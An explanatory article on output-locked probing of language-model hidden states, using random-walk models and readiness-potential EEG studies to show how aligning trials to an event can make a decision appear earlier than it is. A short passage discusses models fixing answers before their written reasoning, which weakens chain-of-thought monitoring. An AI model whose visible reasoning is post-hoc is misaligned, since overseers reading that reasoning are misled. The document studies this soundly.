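# Time-locking to the output token: how it can make a transformer's plans appear to form too early, and how to check

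## Asking when a language model settled on its output

Time-locking means aligning many recordings so that a chosen event falls at position zero in each. Neuroscientists do this with brain recordings, for example by setting zero at the moment a hand moves. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, do it with language models. They set zero at the word or answer a model writes, then count backward to find the earliest position at which that output can already be predicted from the model's internal state. That position seems to show when the model settled on its output. How far to trust this estimate depends on how much the alignment itself affects it, and judging that requires a basic understanding of how a model produces text.

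### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special characters. Each token has a position, counted from the start of the text. Almost all language models today are transformers, which have two main kinds of component, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Attention moves information between positions, and multi-layer perceptrons process it within each position. A layer usually contains one of each, and a model has dozens of layers. After every layer, the model has a vector of a few thousand numbers for each position, called the hidden state. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that Han, Kim and Jeon examined in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), has 32 layers and 2,560 numbers per hidden state, so a 500-token answer gives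 16,000 hidden states to search.

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at position 40 depends only on the first 40 tokens. If a classifier can predict a later word from that state, the information came from the prefix, meaning the prompt plus whatever the model had written so far. But researchers can label a position "sixteen tokens before the answer" only after the answer has appeared.

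The model uses the last-layer hidden state at the current position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. In principle, greedy decoding gives the same output each time for the same prompt. Two sampled runs can share their first forty tokens and then differ, so sampling is better for finding out which continuations were still possible at token forty.

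### Reading a hidden state with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen target from a model's hidden states. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models a string of digits and asked whether a particular digit occurs an even or odd number of times. The model counts in writing, then answers. To build a probe for this task, researchers store the hidden states from many runs, label each run with the model's final answer ("even" or "odd"), and train the classifier on some of the runs. The probe's held-out accuracy is the share of the remaining runs that it classifies correctly.

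Testing a probe on held-out data matters because a flexible probe can memorize its training data. Han and colleagues trained four classifiers of increasing size to read a model's final answer from hidden states recorded before the model had written any reasoning. Accuracy on the training data rose with size from .300 to .959. Accuracy on held-out data stayed between .157 and .193, about what guessing achieves on that task.

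The chance level is the score a probe would get by guessing. With two equally common answers, it is 0.5. If 70 percent of the runs end in "even", a probe that ignores the hidden state and always outputs "even" scores 0.7, so a useful probe has to beat 0.7. Chance was 0.5 for the digit-counting task. In a model that Xu and colleagues had trained on that task, the probe for the final answer scored 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 after the fourth-, third- and second-to-last digits, then 0.97 after the last digit. Scores also vary by layer. The best scores on their tasks came from layers between the middle and the end of the network, so a flat curve from one layer does not rule out a signal in another.

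Many studies report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of accuracy. When there are two possible answers, such as "odd" and "even", AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score for "odd" to a randomly chosen run that ended in "odd" than to a randomly chosen run that ended in "even". If three "odd" runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two "even" runs score 0.5 and 0.2, the "odd" run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe with no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1, whatever the mix of answers.

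Even so, an AUC of 0.5 can be too low a baseline. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that choose between acting and abstaining, a probe predicted the choice with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of the written reasoning and 0.976 at the end. A baseline that used only the text reached 0.631, so the early scores are weak evidence that the model had already decided.

### A rhyme word and a final answer

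Two cases recur in the research, the first of which is a rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. Under greedy decoding it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model could produce such a line, improvisation and planning. An improvising model writes token by token and finds a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. A planning model already has "rabbit" in place at the line break and writes the rest of the line to lead to it. Both can produce the same couplet, so researchers have to intervene on the model's hidden states to tell which happened. Their results differ by model and method. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026)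 reports planning in models with as few as a billion parameters, while Nainani and colleagues found that the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B improvised on the carrot couplet.

The second case is the final answer to a question. Current models often write pages of reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ask whether such a model decides before or after it reasons. People who monitor AI systems for safety read the written reasoning, and they learn less from it if the answer was fixed before most of it appeared. A system that could detect when the model had decided could also save money by stopping the writing there. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut up to 80 percent of the tokens this way on a set of mostly recall questions, with similar accuracy. On harder questions, where the answer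 became readable later, the saving was 30 percent.

### Decodable, committed, used

The claim that "the model had already decided" can mean at least three things, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for all of them.

The weakest claim is that the outcome is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden state at some position better than chance. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this doesn't require planning. When a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its future output is very predictable, so a probe could likely decode many of the coming tokens.

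A stronger claim is that the model has committed, meaning that the outcome no longer changes when the model continues normally. Suppose a model is sampled repeatedly from the same half-written story and introduces a fox seven times out of ten and a bear the other three. A good probe would predict "fox" and be right 70 percent of the time, even though the model had not committed to either animal. Greedy decoding hides this difference because it always produces the same continuation from a given prefix, so the model counts as committed from the first token of every run. Tests of commitment therefore have to sample continuations or interrupt the model. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) does both, cutting the reasoning off at successive steps and sampling an answer at each cut. However, interruption shows what the model would answer if it had to stop now, and a model with a firm answer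 now might still have changed it later.

The third claim is that the model uses the information to produce later text. Hanna and Ameisen reserve the word "planning" for this and set two conditions: an internal representation of the future word must cause the model to write that word, and must also cause it to write a lead-up that suits the word. A probe can't show that either condition is met. The standard test is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run to see whether the output changes.

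A probe can predict a model's output from a hidden state that has little effect on that output. Hanna and Ameisen prompted models with the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. From the last token of the prompt, probes could predict which of four animals would appear, with F1 scores (a measure close to accuracy here) of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3-8B, where chance is about 0.25. They then replaced the hidden states at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other animal appeared in under 10 percent of cases for every model they patched, and the original animal usually remained. So the information the probe found at that token mostly did not determine the animal. This does not fully rule out that something earlier steered the choice, because the patch covered only one position and attention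 could still reach the rest of the original prompt.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, make the same distinction. They call states that a probe can read "planning-compatible" and states that redirect the output when swapped "causally active". In their rhyme tests, only one model had a causally active state at the line break. Intervention results can also be misread. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes reach an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks before any reasoning appears, and that pushing hidden states along the probe's direction flips answers. But the push continued through the tokens where the model writes its answer, so it may have directly affected the choice of that word, as the paper acknowledges.

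In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) do not keep these claims separate. If a probe on the prompt predicts a feature of the response better than trivially, they conclude that the model exhibits response planning. This is partly a choice of definition, and they leave causal tests to future work. They also have models explain before answering, so that the first token of the response does not already reveal the target. Still, a reader who takes "planning" in its everyday sense will think the paper supports the third claim, when its evidence is for the first.

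### The output-locked plot

The usual way to put a date on a decision is a plot of probe accuracy against distance from the output. The recipe has four steps:

1. Collect many runs and find the output event in each, that is, the token or phrase whose origin is in question.
2. Call that position zero and number the earlier positions backward from it. Each number is an offset.
3. At each offset, take the hidden state from every run and have a probe read the outcome.
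4. Plot held-out accuracy against offset.

Researchers call such a plot output-locked. Han and colleagues give a clear example from a synthetic puzzle with several candidate answers, where chance is about .18. They set zero at the first mention of the answer in the model's conclusion. At an offset of sixteen tokens, the probe's accuracy was .182, no better than guessing. It rose to .393 at an offset of four and reached .857 at the token just before the answer.

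Read from left to right, the curve seems to show the answer absent at first, then forming, then being written down. Researchers usually take the leftmost point above chance as the onset of the signal, and the onset as the time of the decision, which here would fall somewhere between sixteen and four tokens before the answer. Dong and colleagues interpreted a curve of this general kind when they probed stories from the first token up to the one just before the animal's name. Accuracy started high, fell, and rose again toward the name, and they proposed three phases: an overall plan, a stretch of local writing, and a final phase in which the accumulated context makes the animal clearer.

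Han and colleagues suggest that a high probe score may arise simply because the model is about to write the answer. They do not draw the usual inference that the model has settled on its output. Two tokens after the answer's first mention, the score had fallen back to .389, which would be odd if the decision were settled.

A more general worry would remain even if that one were dealt with. An output-locked plot compares hidden states selected by how and when each run ended. Because hidden states may resemble the ones just before them, this selection alone can make the outcome readable some way back from zero, as happens even with a random walk whose steps are unpredictable. The apparent onset is then too early, and the error can't be detected from the shape of the curve.

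Five checks help to tell an early decision from an effect of the alignment:

1. **Zero point.** Set zero at something fixed before the outcome, such as the end of the prompt or a line break, and see whether the early signal survives.
2. **Next word.** At the same positions, train a second probe on the candidate the model is about to name, which may not be its final answer.
3. **Cases without the event.** Include comparable stretches of text that do not lead to the output, and compare the probe with a predictor that sees only the text.
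4. **Forward prediction.** Predict the outcome from an unfinished prefix, without knowing when the output will come, or whether it will come at all.
5. **Intervention.** Change the hidden state at the supposed time of decision and see whether the output changes with it.

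## Why aligning to an event makes the outcome appear decided earlier

The random-walk example comes from neuroscience. In several experiments, people chose freely between a left and a right button while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Classifiers trained on the recordings distinguished left from right trials better than chance several seconds before the moment people reported deciding. Many researchers took this to mean that the brain had information about the choice before the person was aware of choosing. Rusconi and Valleriani (2016), in *Predict or classify*, tested that inference on artificial data. They built a process in which the recorded signal does not help predict the next outcome, applied the same kind of analysis, and still got a curve that rises well before zero.

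### A walker and two lights that seldom work

A walker moves along a line of positions between two walls. At each time step, the walker flips a fair coin to choose between moving one position left and one position right. At a wall, the choice is between staying put for that step and moving one position away from the wall. In the long run, the walker spends equal time at every position.

Each wall has a light and a button, and the walker presses the button on every visit. The buttons have power only at random moments, unrelated to the walker's position. If the power is on, the light flashes for one step. If not, nothing happens and the walk continues.

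The switch stands for a veto. People in button-press experiments sometimes report suppressing an urge to move, so a brain state can be necessary for an action without being enough to produce it. In the same way, the walker must be at the left wall for the left light to flash, but being there isn't enough. Rusconi and Valleriani considered the case in which power is so rare that the walker wanders over the whole room many times between powered moments. The walker's current position then doesn't help predict which light will flash next.

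A trial is the stretch of walk that leads up to a flash. The switch works independently of the walker, so a random flash of the left light is equivalent to a random visit to the left wall, and the simulation did not need to include the switch. For each left trial, Rusconi and Valleriani generated a long walk, picked one visit to the left wall at random and kept the steps before it. They made right trials the same way from visits to the right wall, with a new walk for every trial, and aligned all the trials so that the flash fell at time zero.

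At each time step they then trained a separate support-vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its only input was the walker's position on each trial, so the boundary was a single cut-off point. They trained it on all the trials except one left-right pair, tested it on that pair, and repeated this until every pair had been tested. They averaged the results over 500 simulated participants.

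On the line, accuracy was above 50 percent many steps before the flash and climbed to 100 percent at the flash. On a complete graph, where the walker can jump from any position to any other in a single step with equal probability, accuracy was 50 percent at every step before the flash, even though the trials were cut the same way. On a line with some extra links between positions, the accuracy curve was between the other two.

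Averaging makes the effect look even more like a decision. Suppose a fair coin determines the walker's every step along seven positions, numbered from 0 at the left wall to 6 at the right, with the midpoint at 3. In trials that end with a left light, the walker's average position is 2.7 twenty steps before the flash, 2.0 ten steps before, 1.4 five steps before and 0 at the flash. On a plot, the walker seems to be heading for the left wall, but the average moves left only because these trials are the ones that ended there.

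### Deriving the curve

The curve does not depend on the details of support-vector machines. A short calculation gives the best accuracy any classifier could reach from the walker's position.

Pᵏ(left, j) is the probability that a walker who starts at the left wall is at position j after k steps. The analysis uses the reverse probability, that k steps ago a walker who is now at the left wall was at j. The two are equal for this walk because all positions are equally common and a step from one position to another is as likely as the step back.

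Half the trials end on the left and half on the right. For each position j, the best guess is the outcome that more often follows it, so the probability of being right is

Σⱼ max[ ½ Pᵏ(left, j), ½ Pᵏ(right, j) ].

The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them. The probabilities for each wall add up to 1, which leaves

best accuracy = ½ + ¼ Σⱼ | Pᵏ(left, j) − Pᵏ(right, j) |.

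If left and right trials never share a position at that step, the sum is 2 and the accuracy is 100 percent. If the walker's position has the same distribution in both, the sum is 0 and the accuracy is 50 percent.

A line of three positions (left wall, middle, right wall) is small enough to do by hand:

| Steps before the light | Probabilities in left trials | Probabilities in right trials | Sum of gaps | Best accuracy |
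|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | ½, ½, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | ½, ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼, ½ | ½ | 62.5% |
| 3 | ⅜, ⅜, ¼ | ¼, ⅜, ⅜ | ¼ | 56.25% |

One step before a left light, the walker was equally likely to be at the left wall already or in the middle. A position at a wall reveals the outcome, but the middle is equally common in left and right trials, so a guess from there is right only half the time. Overall, guessing the outcome from the walker's position one step before the light is right 75 percent of the time. Each further step back halves the accuracy's lead over chance.

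Rusconi and Valleriani simulated the seven-position line and one other size. Guessing the nearer wall is 100 percent accurate at the flash and for the two steps before it, because a walker cannot get from the midpoint to a wall in two steps. Five steps before the flash, 32 typical left trials would be divided among the seven positions, from the left wall to the right, as 10, 10, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 0. Right trials give the mirror image. The guess is correct in 25 of the 32 trials, plus half of the 5 in which the walker is at the midpoint, or 85.9 percent. Accuracy is 71.5 percent ten steps before the flash and 57.6 percent twenty steps before it.

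### Relaxation time

On both networks, the classifier receives the walker's position and the lights follow the same rule, but the networks differ in how long a position affects later ones. After one jump on the complete graph, the walker is equally likely to be anywhere, so Pᵏ(left, j) and Pᵏ(right, j) are equal for every k above zero and the formula gives 50 percent. On the line, a walker who was near the left wall a few steps ago is probably still near it.

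Relaxation time measures how long this persistence lasts. Any uneven starting distribution of the walker evens out step by step, and its slowest-fading part shrinks by a constant factor λ each time. In matrix terms, λ is the largest eigenvalue below 1 of the table of step probabilities. The relaxation time is

τ = −1 / ln λ,

the number of steps in which that slowest part shrinks to about 37 percent of its size. For a line of N positions under these rules, λ = cos(π/N). Three positions give λ = 0.5, hence the halving in the table above, and a relaxation time of 1.4 steps. Seven positions give λ ≈ 0.901 and τ = −1/ln cos(π/7) ≈ 9.6 steps. The accuracies fit: the lead over chance is 21.5 percentage points at ten steps and 7.6 at twenty, a fall to about 35 percent over slightly more than one relaxation time.

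Rusconi and Valleriani also simulated a line of twelve positions, with a relaxation time of about 29 steps. The formula gives these best accuracies for the four cases:

| Steps before the light | Complete graph | 3 positions | 7 positions | 12 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 51.6% | 85.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 50.0% | 71.5% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 50% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 81.1% |

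Suppose a researcher dates the onset of the signal to the earliest step at which accuracy exceeds 55 percent. The onset is 23 steps before the light in the room with seven positions and 73 steps before it in the room with twelve. The choice between left and right happens in the same way in both rooms, so the extra 50 steps reflect only the slower walk. A moderately larger room moves the onset this far because the relaxation time grows roughly with the square of the number of positions.

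This matters when comparing parts of a system. In the button-press experiments, some brain regions gave above-chance accuracy early, and others did so late or not at all. The order of these onsets may reflect the regions' relaxation times rather than the order in which they take part in the decision. Rusconi and Valleriani suggest that the regions differ because large, slow, sparsely connected networks produce a strong rise, while small, fast, densely connected ones produce little. They offer this as an interpretation and did not test it on brain data.

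The recording rate also matters. If someone recorded the seven-position walker's position only once every 50 steps, the last record before the flash would identify the outcome with 50.3 percent accuracy, so the line would look like the complete graph.

Because the walk looks the same run forward or backward, the walker's position five steps after a flash identifies which light flashed with 85.9 percent accuracy, the same as its position five steps before. The later position identifies the light because it still reflects where the walker has just been, even though the outcome was already decided by then. The rise in accuracy before the flash has the same cause, so it doesn't show when the outcome was decided either.

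### Two kinds of mutual information

Rusconi and Valleriani describe the same problem in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means entropy, written H and measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a known result has an entropy of 0. If X is the walker's position and R the outcome (left or right), the mutual information is

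I(X; R) = H(R) − H(R | X),

where H(R | X) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the position is known.

The unconstrained version takes X, the walker's position, at a moment chosen without regard to when the next light will come. Left and right lights are equally common, so H(R) = 1 bit. When power is very rare, the walker will cross the room many times before the next flash, and its position at the flash will not depend on X. Left and right are therefore equally likely whatever X is, so H(R | X) is also 1 bit and I(X; R) = 1 − 1 = 0.

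The time-locked version adds a condition:

I₀(X; R) = I(X; R | the outcome occurs at time 0),

with X taken a fixed number of steps before time 0. H(R) is still 1 bit, but H(R | X) is smaller. One step before the light on the three-position line, the walker is at a wall in half the trials, which leaves no uncertainty, and in the middle in the other half, which leaves 1 bit. The average is 0.5, so I₀ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. On the seven-position line I₀ is still 0.57 bits five steps before the light.

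The walker, the room and the lights are the same in both calculations. The information rises from zero because one calculation also uses the fact that a flash occurs at a particular time, which means the walker is at one of the two walls at that time. A researcher who cuts trials backward from the flash builds this fact into every trial, but an observer following the walk as it happens doesn't know it.

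### Whether the signal is real information

A critic could object that the classifier's prediction is sound. A walker near the left wall is more likely to be at the left wall five steps from now than at the right one, so if a light flashes then, it will probably be the left one.

This is correct, and it limits the sense in which the trials contain no predictive information. Take a walker one step from the left wall on the seven-position line, and suppose the buttons have power at 1 percent of steps. If we know that a light will flash in exactly five steps, the probability that it will be the left light is 10/11, or about 91 percent. Without knowing that, the probability that the next light will be the left one is 52 percent. A flash follows exactly five steps later only about one time in 290. The time-locked classifier is right about those rare occasions, so its accuracy measures how well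 one can predict the outcome given that one occurs exactly k steps from now. To support the claim that the choice had already been made, one would need to measure how well one can predict whichever outcome comes next.

The usual statistical safeguards cannot detect the difference. Cross-validation uses held-out trials, but researchers cut these backward from a flash too, so the link between position and outcome is as strong in them as in the training data. A significance test calculates how often guessing would do as well. With 100 test trials at five steps before the flash, the best classifier gets about 86 right, and guessing would match that less than once in a billion attempts. The test correctly rejects guessing, but it doesn't show whether the relation would hold without the selection, and collecting more trials only makes the result more significant.

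Selection also hides how often the same signal occurs without the event. With power at 1 percent of steps, 99 out of 100 visits to a wall produce no light, and none of those visits ends a trial. Anyone looking only at the trials sees that every walker who reached the wall at time zero turned on a light. Rusconi and Valleriani write that signals that are necessary but not sufficient for an event will seem to be both.

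They present the model as a *reductio ad absurdum*. If above-chance accuracy before the event were enough to show an early decision, it would show one in the walker too, but the walker by construction makes no early decision. This refutes the general inference, but it doesn't establish whether the early rise in any particular experiment has the same cause. Their walk has no drift, or steady push toward a threshold. They acknowledge that earlier states can predict the decision in models with drift, where information about the decision accumulates over time. Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, argue that aligning to movement helps explain the slow build-up that scalp electrodes record before voluntary movements, though they also discuss findings that challenge this view.

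### If the lights always work

Position carries no information about the next light only if the power is rarely on. If the buttons always worked, every visit to a wall would produce a flash, so the next light would be at the next wall the walker reaches, and the walker's position would predict it well. On the seven-position line, the probability of reaching the left wall first is 5/6 from position 1, 4/6 from position 2, and one half from the midpoint. A walker already at the left wall would trigger the left light next with probability 11/12. Averaged over all seven positions, guessing the nearer wall would predict the next light correctly 76 percent of the time. The unconstrained information would be about 0.29 bits instead of zero.

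The time-locked curve does not change at all. A random flash is still a random visit to a wall, whether the power is on always or almost never, so the trials have the same distribution:

| Share of steps with power | Accuracy in predicting the next light | Time-locked accuracy, 5 steps before |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76.2% | 85.9% |
| 10% | 60.5% | 85.9% |
| 1% | 51.5% | 85.9% |
| 0.1% | 50.2% | 85.9% |

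The same curve is therefore compatible with a signal that predicts the next outcome fairly well and with one that barely predicts it.

Time-locking can exaggerate a signal's predictive value even when the signal does predict something. Rusconi and Valleriani give the example of a walker one step from the left wall with the power always on. The left light has a one-half probability of flashing at the next step, because the coin may send the walker the other way. Given that some light flashes at the next step, the probability that it is the left one is 1. They use the example to show how much the extra condition adds, but it does not support their stronger result that the signal has no predictive value, since the left light will come first five times out of six from that position.

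To find out where a real system falls in this range, researchers need to know how often the same states occur without the event. Rusconi and Valleriani propose treating each recorded pattern as a position, estimating how the system moves between positions, and calculating the unconstrained information from those estimates. The method needs long recordings made both when the event occurs and when it does not, so they think brain scanners are probably unsuitable. Electrodes on the scalp or inside the brain might be adequate.

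## What brain recordings showed when a no-movement control was added

The random walk shows that alignment can make an outcome look decided early, but not that this happened in any experiment on people. Checking that requires recordings in which no movement follows, but for about fifty years most studies of voluntary movement analyzed only recordings that ended in movement. *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement* (Jeay-Bizot et al., 2026) added a matched no-event control. The slow build-up before movement was still there, but it predicted the movement only shortly before it happened.

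### The readiness potential

In 1965, Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke published an experiment in which volunteers bent a finger whenever they liked, leaving 15 to 25 seconds between movements. Electrodes recorded the voltage on the scalp over the motor cortex, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). As Armstrong, Sale and Cunnington (2018) explain in *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, Kornhuber and Deecke aligned many recordings to the start of the movement and averaged them. The average drifted slowly negative from about 1.5 seconds before the finger moved, a drift called the readiness potential. The classical interpretation is that it reflects the brain preparing that particular movement, so the person must have decided to move by the time the drift starts.

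In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to watch a dot circling a clock face and report where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. The readiness potential began before the reported urge. Armstrong and colleagues put the gap at 500 to 800 milliseconds, while *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* (Soon, 2017) puts it at about 300 milliseconds. Critics replied that people cannot time an urge precisely enough for such a short gap to mean much.

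A much longer gap would overcome the critics' objections, and Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) reported one in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*. Their participants lay in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen in the brain and watched letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a left or a right button, then identified the letter that was on the screen when they decided. As early as seven seconds before the decision, a classifier trained on activity patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, predicted which button they would press. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so the researchers put the true lead at up to ten seconds. Accuracy was modest, and Soon puts it at about 60 percent for this study and two later ones, against a chance level of 50.

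In the scanner study, Soon and colleagues mainly tried to predict which button a person would press, which is like predicting which of the walker's two lights will flash. The readiness potential concerns when a person moves, or whether they are about to move at all. Soon and colleagues also predicted when people would decide, up to five seconds ahead, but mostly from different brain regions. In both lines of work, every recording in the analysis ended in a movement.

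### A ramp made from noise

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed a way for the readiness potential to arise without an early decision. In their model, a quantity x stands for activity in the brain's movement areas. Over each short time step Δt it changes by

change in x = I·Δt − k·x·Δt + noise.

I is a constant push representing the instruction to move at some point. The term with k is a leak that pulls x back toward zero. When x reaches a threshold, the brain is committed to moving, and the movement follows about 150 milliseconds later. With the published settings, the push alone would bring x to a plateau just below the threshold, so the moment of crossing depends on the noise.

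On any one trial x wanders up and down. The average aligned to the crossing is a smooth ramp because every trial in it ended in a crossing, just as every left trial of the random walk ended at the left wall. Schurger and colleagues call the cause of the ramp a "backward selection bias". Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, found that the average of x takes about five seconds to reach 90 percent of its plateau, which implies a relaxation time of roughly two seconds. With that relaxation time, one would expect the ramp to start about a second or two before movement.

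They chose the model's settings to match how long 14 people waited before pressing a button, then compared the averaged x with the same people's readiness potentials. The model accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the curve between 3 and 0.15 seconds before movement. They also tested a new prediction. If activity is always drifting toward and away from the threshold, a person interrupted while it happens to be high should respond faster. They played clicks at random times, so participants could not prepare for them, and told participants to press as soon as they heard one. The fastest third of the responses followed a more negative voltage in the half second before the click than the slowest third did.

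However, Bogler and colleagues show that a model with an early decision also fits. In their model, activity starts at a random level and climbs to the threshold in a straight line at a random rate. Both values are set when the trial begins, so the time of the movement is fixed from the start. Averaging backward from the threshold still gives a similar ramp, and the model also predicts faster responses to clicks when activity is closer to the threshold. They add that in the original model the constant push supplies most of the input, while the noise averages out to about zero and mainly explains why some waits are longer than others. They consider the dispute between early and late decisions unresolved. Schurger and colleagues wrote that they had shown what the readiness potential could reflect, but had not proved that it does.

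We therefore can't tell from the shape of the average when the decision happens. It helps to know how often the same activity occurs when nobody moves.

### Slides that advance by themselves

Jeay-Bizot and colleagues showed people a slideshow of nature photographs. Before each photograph, the word "manual" or "automatic" appeared for one second. On manual trials, participants pressed a button with the right index finger whenever they wanted the next picture, after waiting at least about three seconds without counting. On automatic trials, they only watched, and the computer changed the slide after a delay drawn from that participant's viewing times on manual trials. Both kinds of trial therefore lasted about equally long and ended in a slide change the participant was waiting for, but only manual trials ended in a movement.

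The analysis covered 15 people with 350 to 1,400 trials each, half manual and half automatic. Time zero was the slide change in both conditions. The researchers moved a half-second window through the EEG in steps of 0.02 seconds and at each step trained a classifier to tell manual from automatic trials. Each classifier combined 200 simple rules, each comparing one feature of the signal with a cut-off. The researchers tested the classifiers on held-out trials. They labeled each window by its last moment, so a score plotted at 0.3 seconds before the slide change used nothing recorded after that time.

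First they repeated the traditional analysis and averaged the manual trials. The expected slow ramp appeared. Its onset depended heavily on the method for finding it, so they used three. The "by eye" method takes the last time the curve crosses its baseline. The area method works backward from the movement until it has covered 90 percent of the area under the ramp. The t-test method takes the first of three consecutive time points that differ significantly from the baseline. They applied the same methods to the classifier's AUC:

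| Onset method | Averaged ramp, manual trials | Classifier, manual against automatic |
|---|---|---|
| By eye | 1.13 s before | 0.44 s before |
| 90 percent of area | 0.77 s before | 0.34 s before |
| t-test | 0.53 s before | 0.10 s before |

By every method, the classifier began to succeed 0.4 to 0.7 seconds after the ramp began. Its AUC then climbed steeply, reaching 0.87 just after the button press. A few participants account for much of the early rise. Without three outliers, the t-test onset moves from 0.10 to 0.02 seconds before the slide change. In the median participant, the AUC did not stay clearly above 0.5 until 0.02 seconds after the slide change.

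Part of the reason is that automatic trials also have a ramp. Judged by eye, it begins 1.01 seconds before the slide change, almost as early as on manual trials, but with the t-test method the estimate is only 0.22 seconds. People often show this kind of slow drift when they are waiting for something to happen. If we analyzed only manual trials, we would count this anticipation as preparation to move.

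Jeay-Bizot and colleagues compare the problem to dieting. People who start a diet have usually gained weight beforehand, so their average weight, aligned to the first day of the diet, would show a clear rise before that day. The rise doesn't mean they decided to diet when it began, and many people gain weight without ever dieting.

### An earlier window as the control

Other researchers had already used classifiers to test how early a movement can be predicted. Several had no separate no-movement condition, so they compared activity just before the movement with activity from earlier in the same trial, which they treated as "no movement".

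Jeay-Bizot and colleagues also ran that analysis on their own recordings. The "no movement" examples were the windows from 3 to 2.5 seconds before the button press, and the classifier had to distinguish them from each later window in turn. The classifier succeeded earlier than it had with automatic trials as the control, by about one second when they dated its success trial by trial and by about two seconds when they dated it from each participant's AUC. Both analyses used the same recordings, participants and type of classifier, and differed only in the control.

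They then tried both comparisons on two artificial data sets with no early signal to find. One came from the accumulator model, aligned to the threshold crossing. The other was pink noise, a random signal in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, describes making it by generating independent random numbers, splitting them into their component frequencies, strengthening the slow ones relative to the fast ones, and recombining them. Neighboring values then resemble each other, as they do in brain recordings. The researchers randomly labeled half of the 1,400 trials in each data set "manual" and the other half "automatic."

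The two labels were impossible to tell apart by design, and the AUC stayed near 0.5. But the AUC ramped up in both data sets in the earlier-window comparison. In the accumulator data, it leveled off just below 1 after the crossing. The ramp was similar when the control came from before the start of the trial, as it does in some studies.

The accumulator result is easy to explain, since x is at the threshold at time zero on every trial and lower, on average, a few seconds before. Pink noise is more puzzling because nothing happens at time zero. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues attribute its ramp to persistence, which makes nearby moments similar and distant ones different, but persistence alone should not be enough. If the noise has the same statistical properties throughout a trial, a classifier that sees one window at a time cannot tell early windows from late ones. A likely explanation is baseline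 correction, a routine step the team applied to its brain recordings. It subtracts each trial's average over an early stretch, here 4 to 3 seconds before movement. The signal then stays close to zero just after that stretch and wanders further away over time, so a classifier can recognize late windows by their larger values, positive or negative.

### Two separate faults

The traditional approach can go wrong in two ways, and a study can have one fault without the other. It may select only trials that end in the event, as with the walker. It may also use an earlier window of the same trial as the control. The classifier then learns to distinguish late windows from early ones, and anything that changes during a trial can help it, including growing anticipation or a slow drift in the signal.

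Soon and colleagues predicted left against right by comparing the two kinds of trial at the same distance from the decision. This avoided the earlier-window fault, but all their trials ended in a button press. The pink-noise simulation was the reverse, with an earlier-window control but no event to select on. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022) reported predicting movements several seconds ahead. It took its control segments at random from the same trials as the movements, and Jeay-Bizot and colleagues object that the whole analysis is therefore still conditional on a movement.

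The automatic trials remove the earlier-window fault, because the classifier compares manual and automatic windows at the same distance from the slide change. They only partly deal with selection. They show what happens when no movement follows, but the manual trials are still selected for ending in a press at time zero. On the seven-position line, for example, the best classifier could tell walkers five steps before a left light from walkers at randomly chosen moments with 68 percent accuracy, although nothing had been decided.

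Early failure of the classifier is therefore more informative than early success. If the classifier had succeeded a full second before movement, an early decision and activity drifting toward a threshold could have explained it equally well. One of the two reviewers whose comments the journal *eLife* published with the preprint makes the similar point that an early difference could reflect the lead-up to a decision rather than the decision itself. Early failure is informative because a brain already committed to pressing the button should differ from one that is only waiting for the slide to change. But it counts as evidence only if the classifier could have detected that difference.

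### Could the classifier have missed an early signal?

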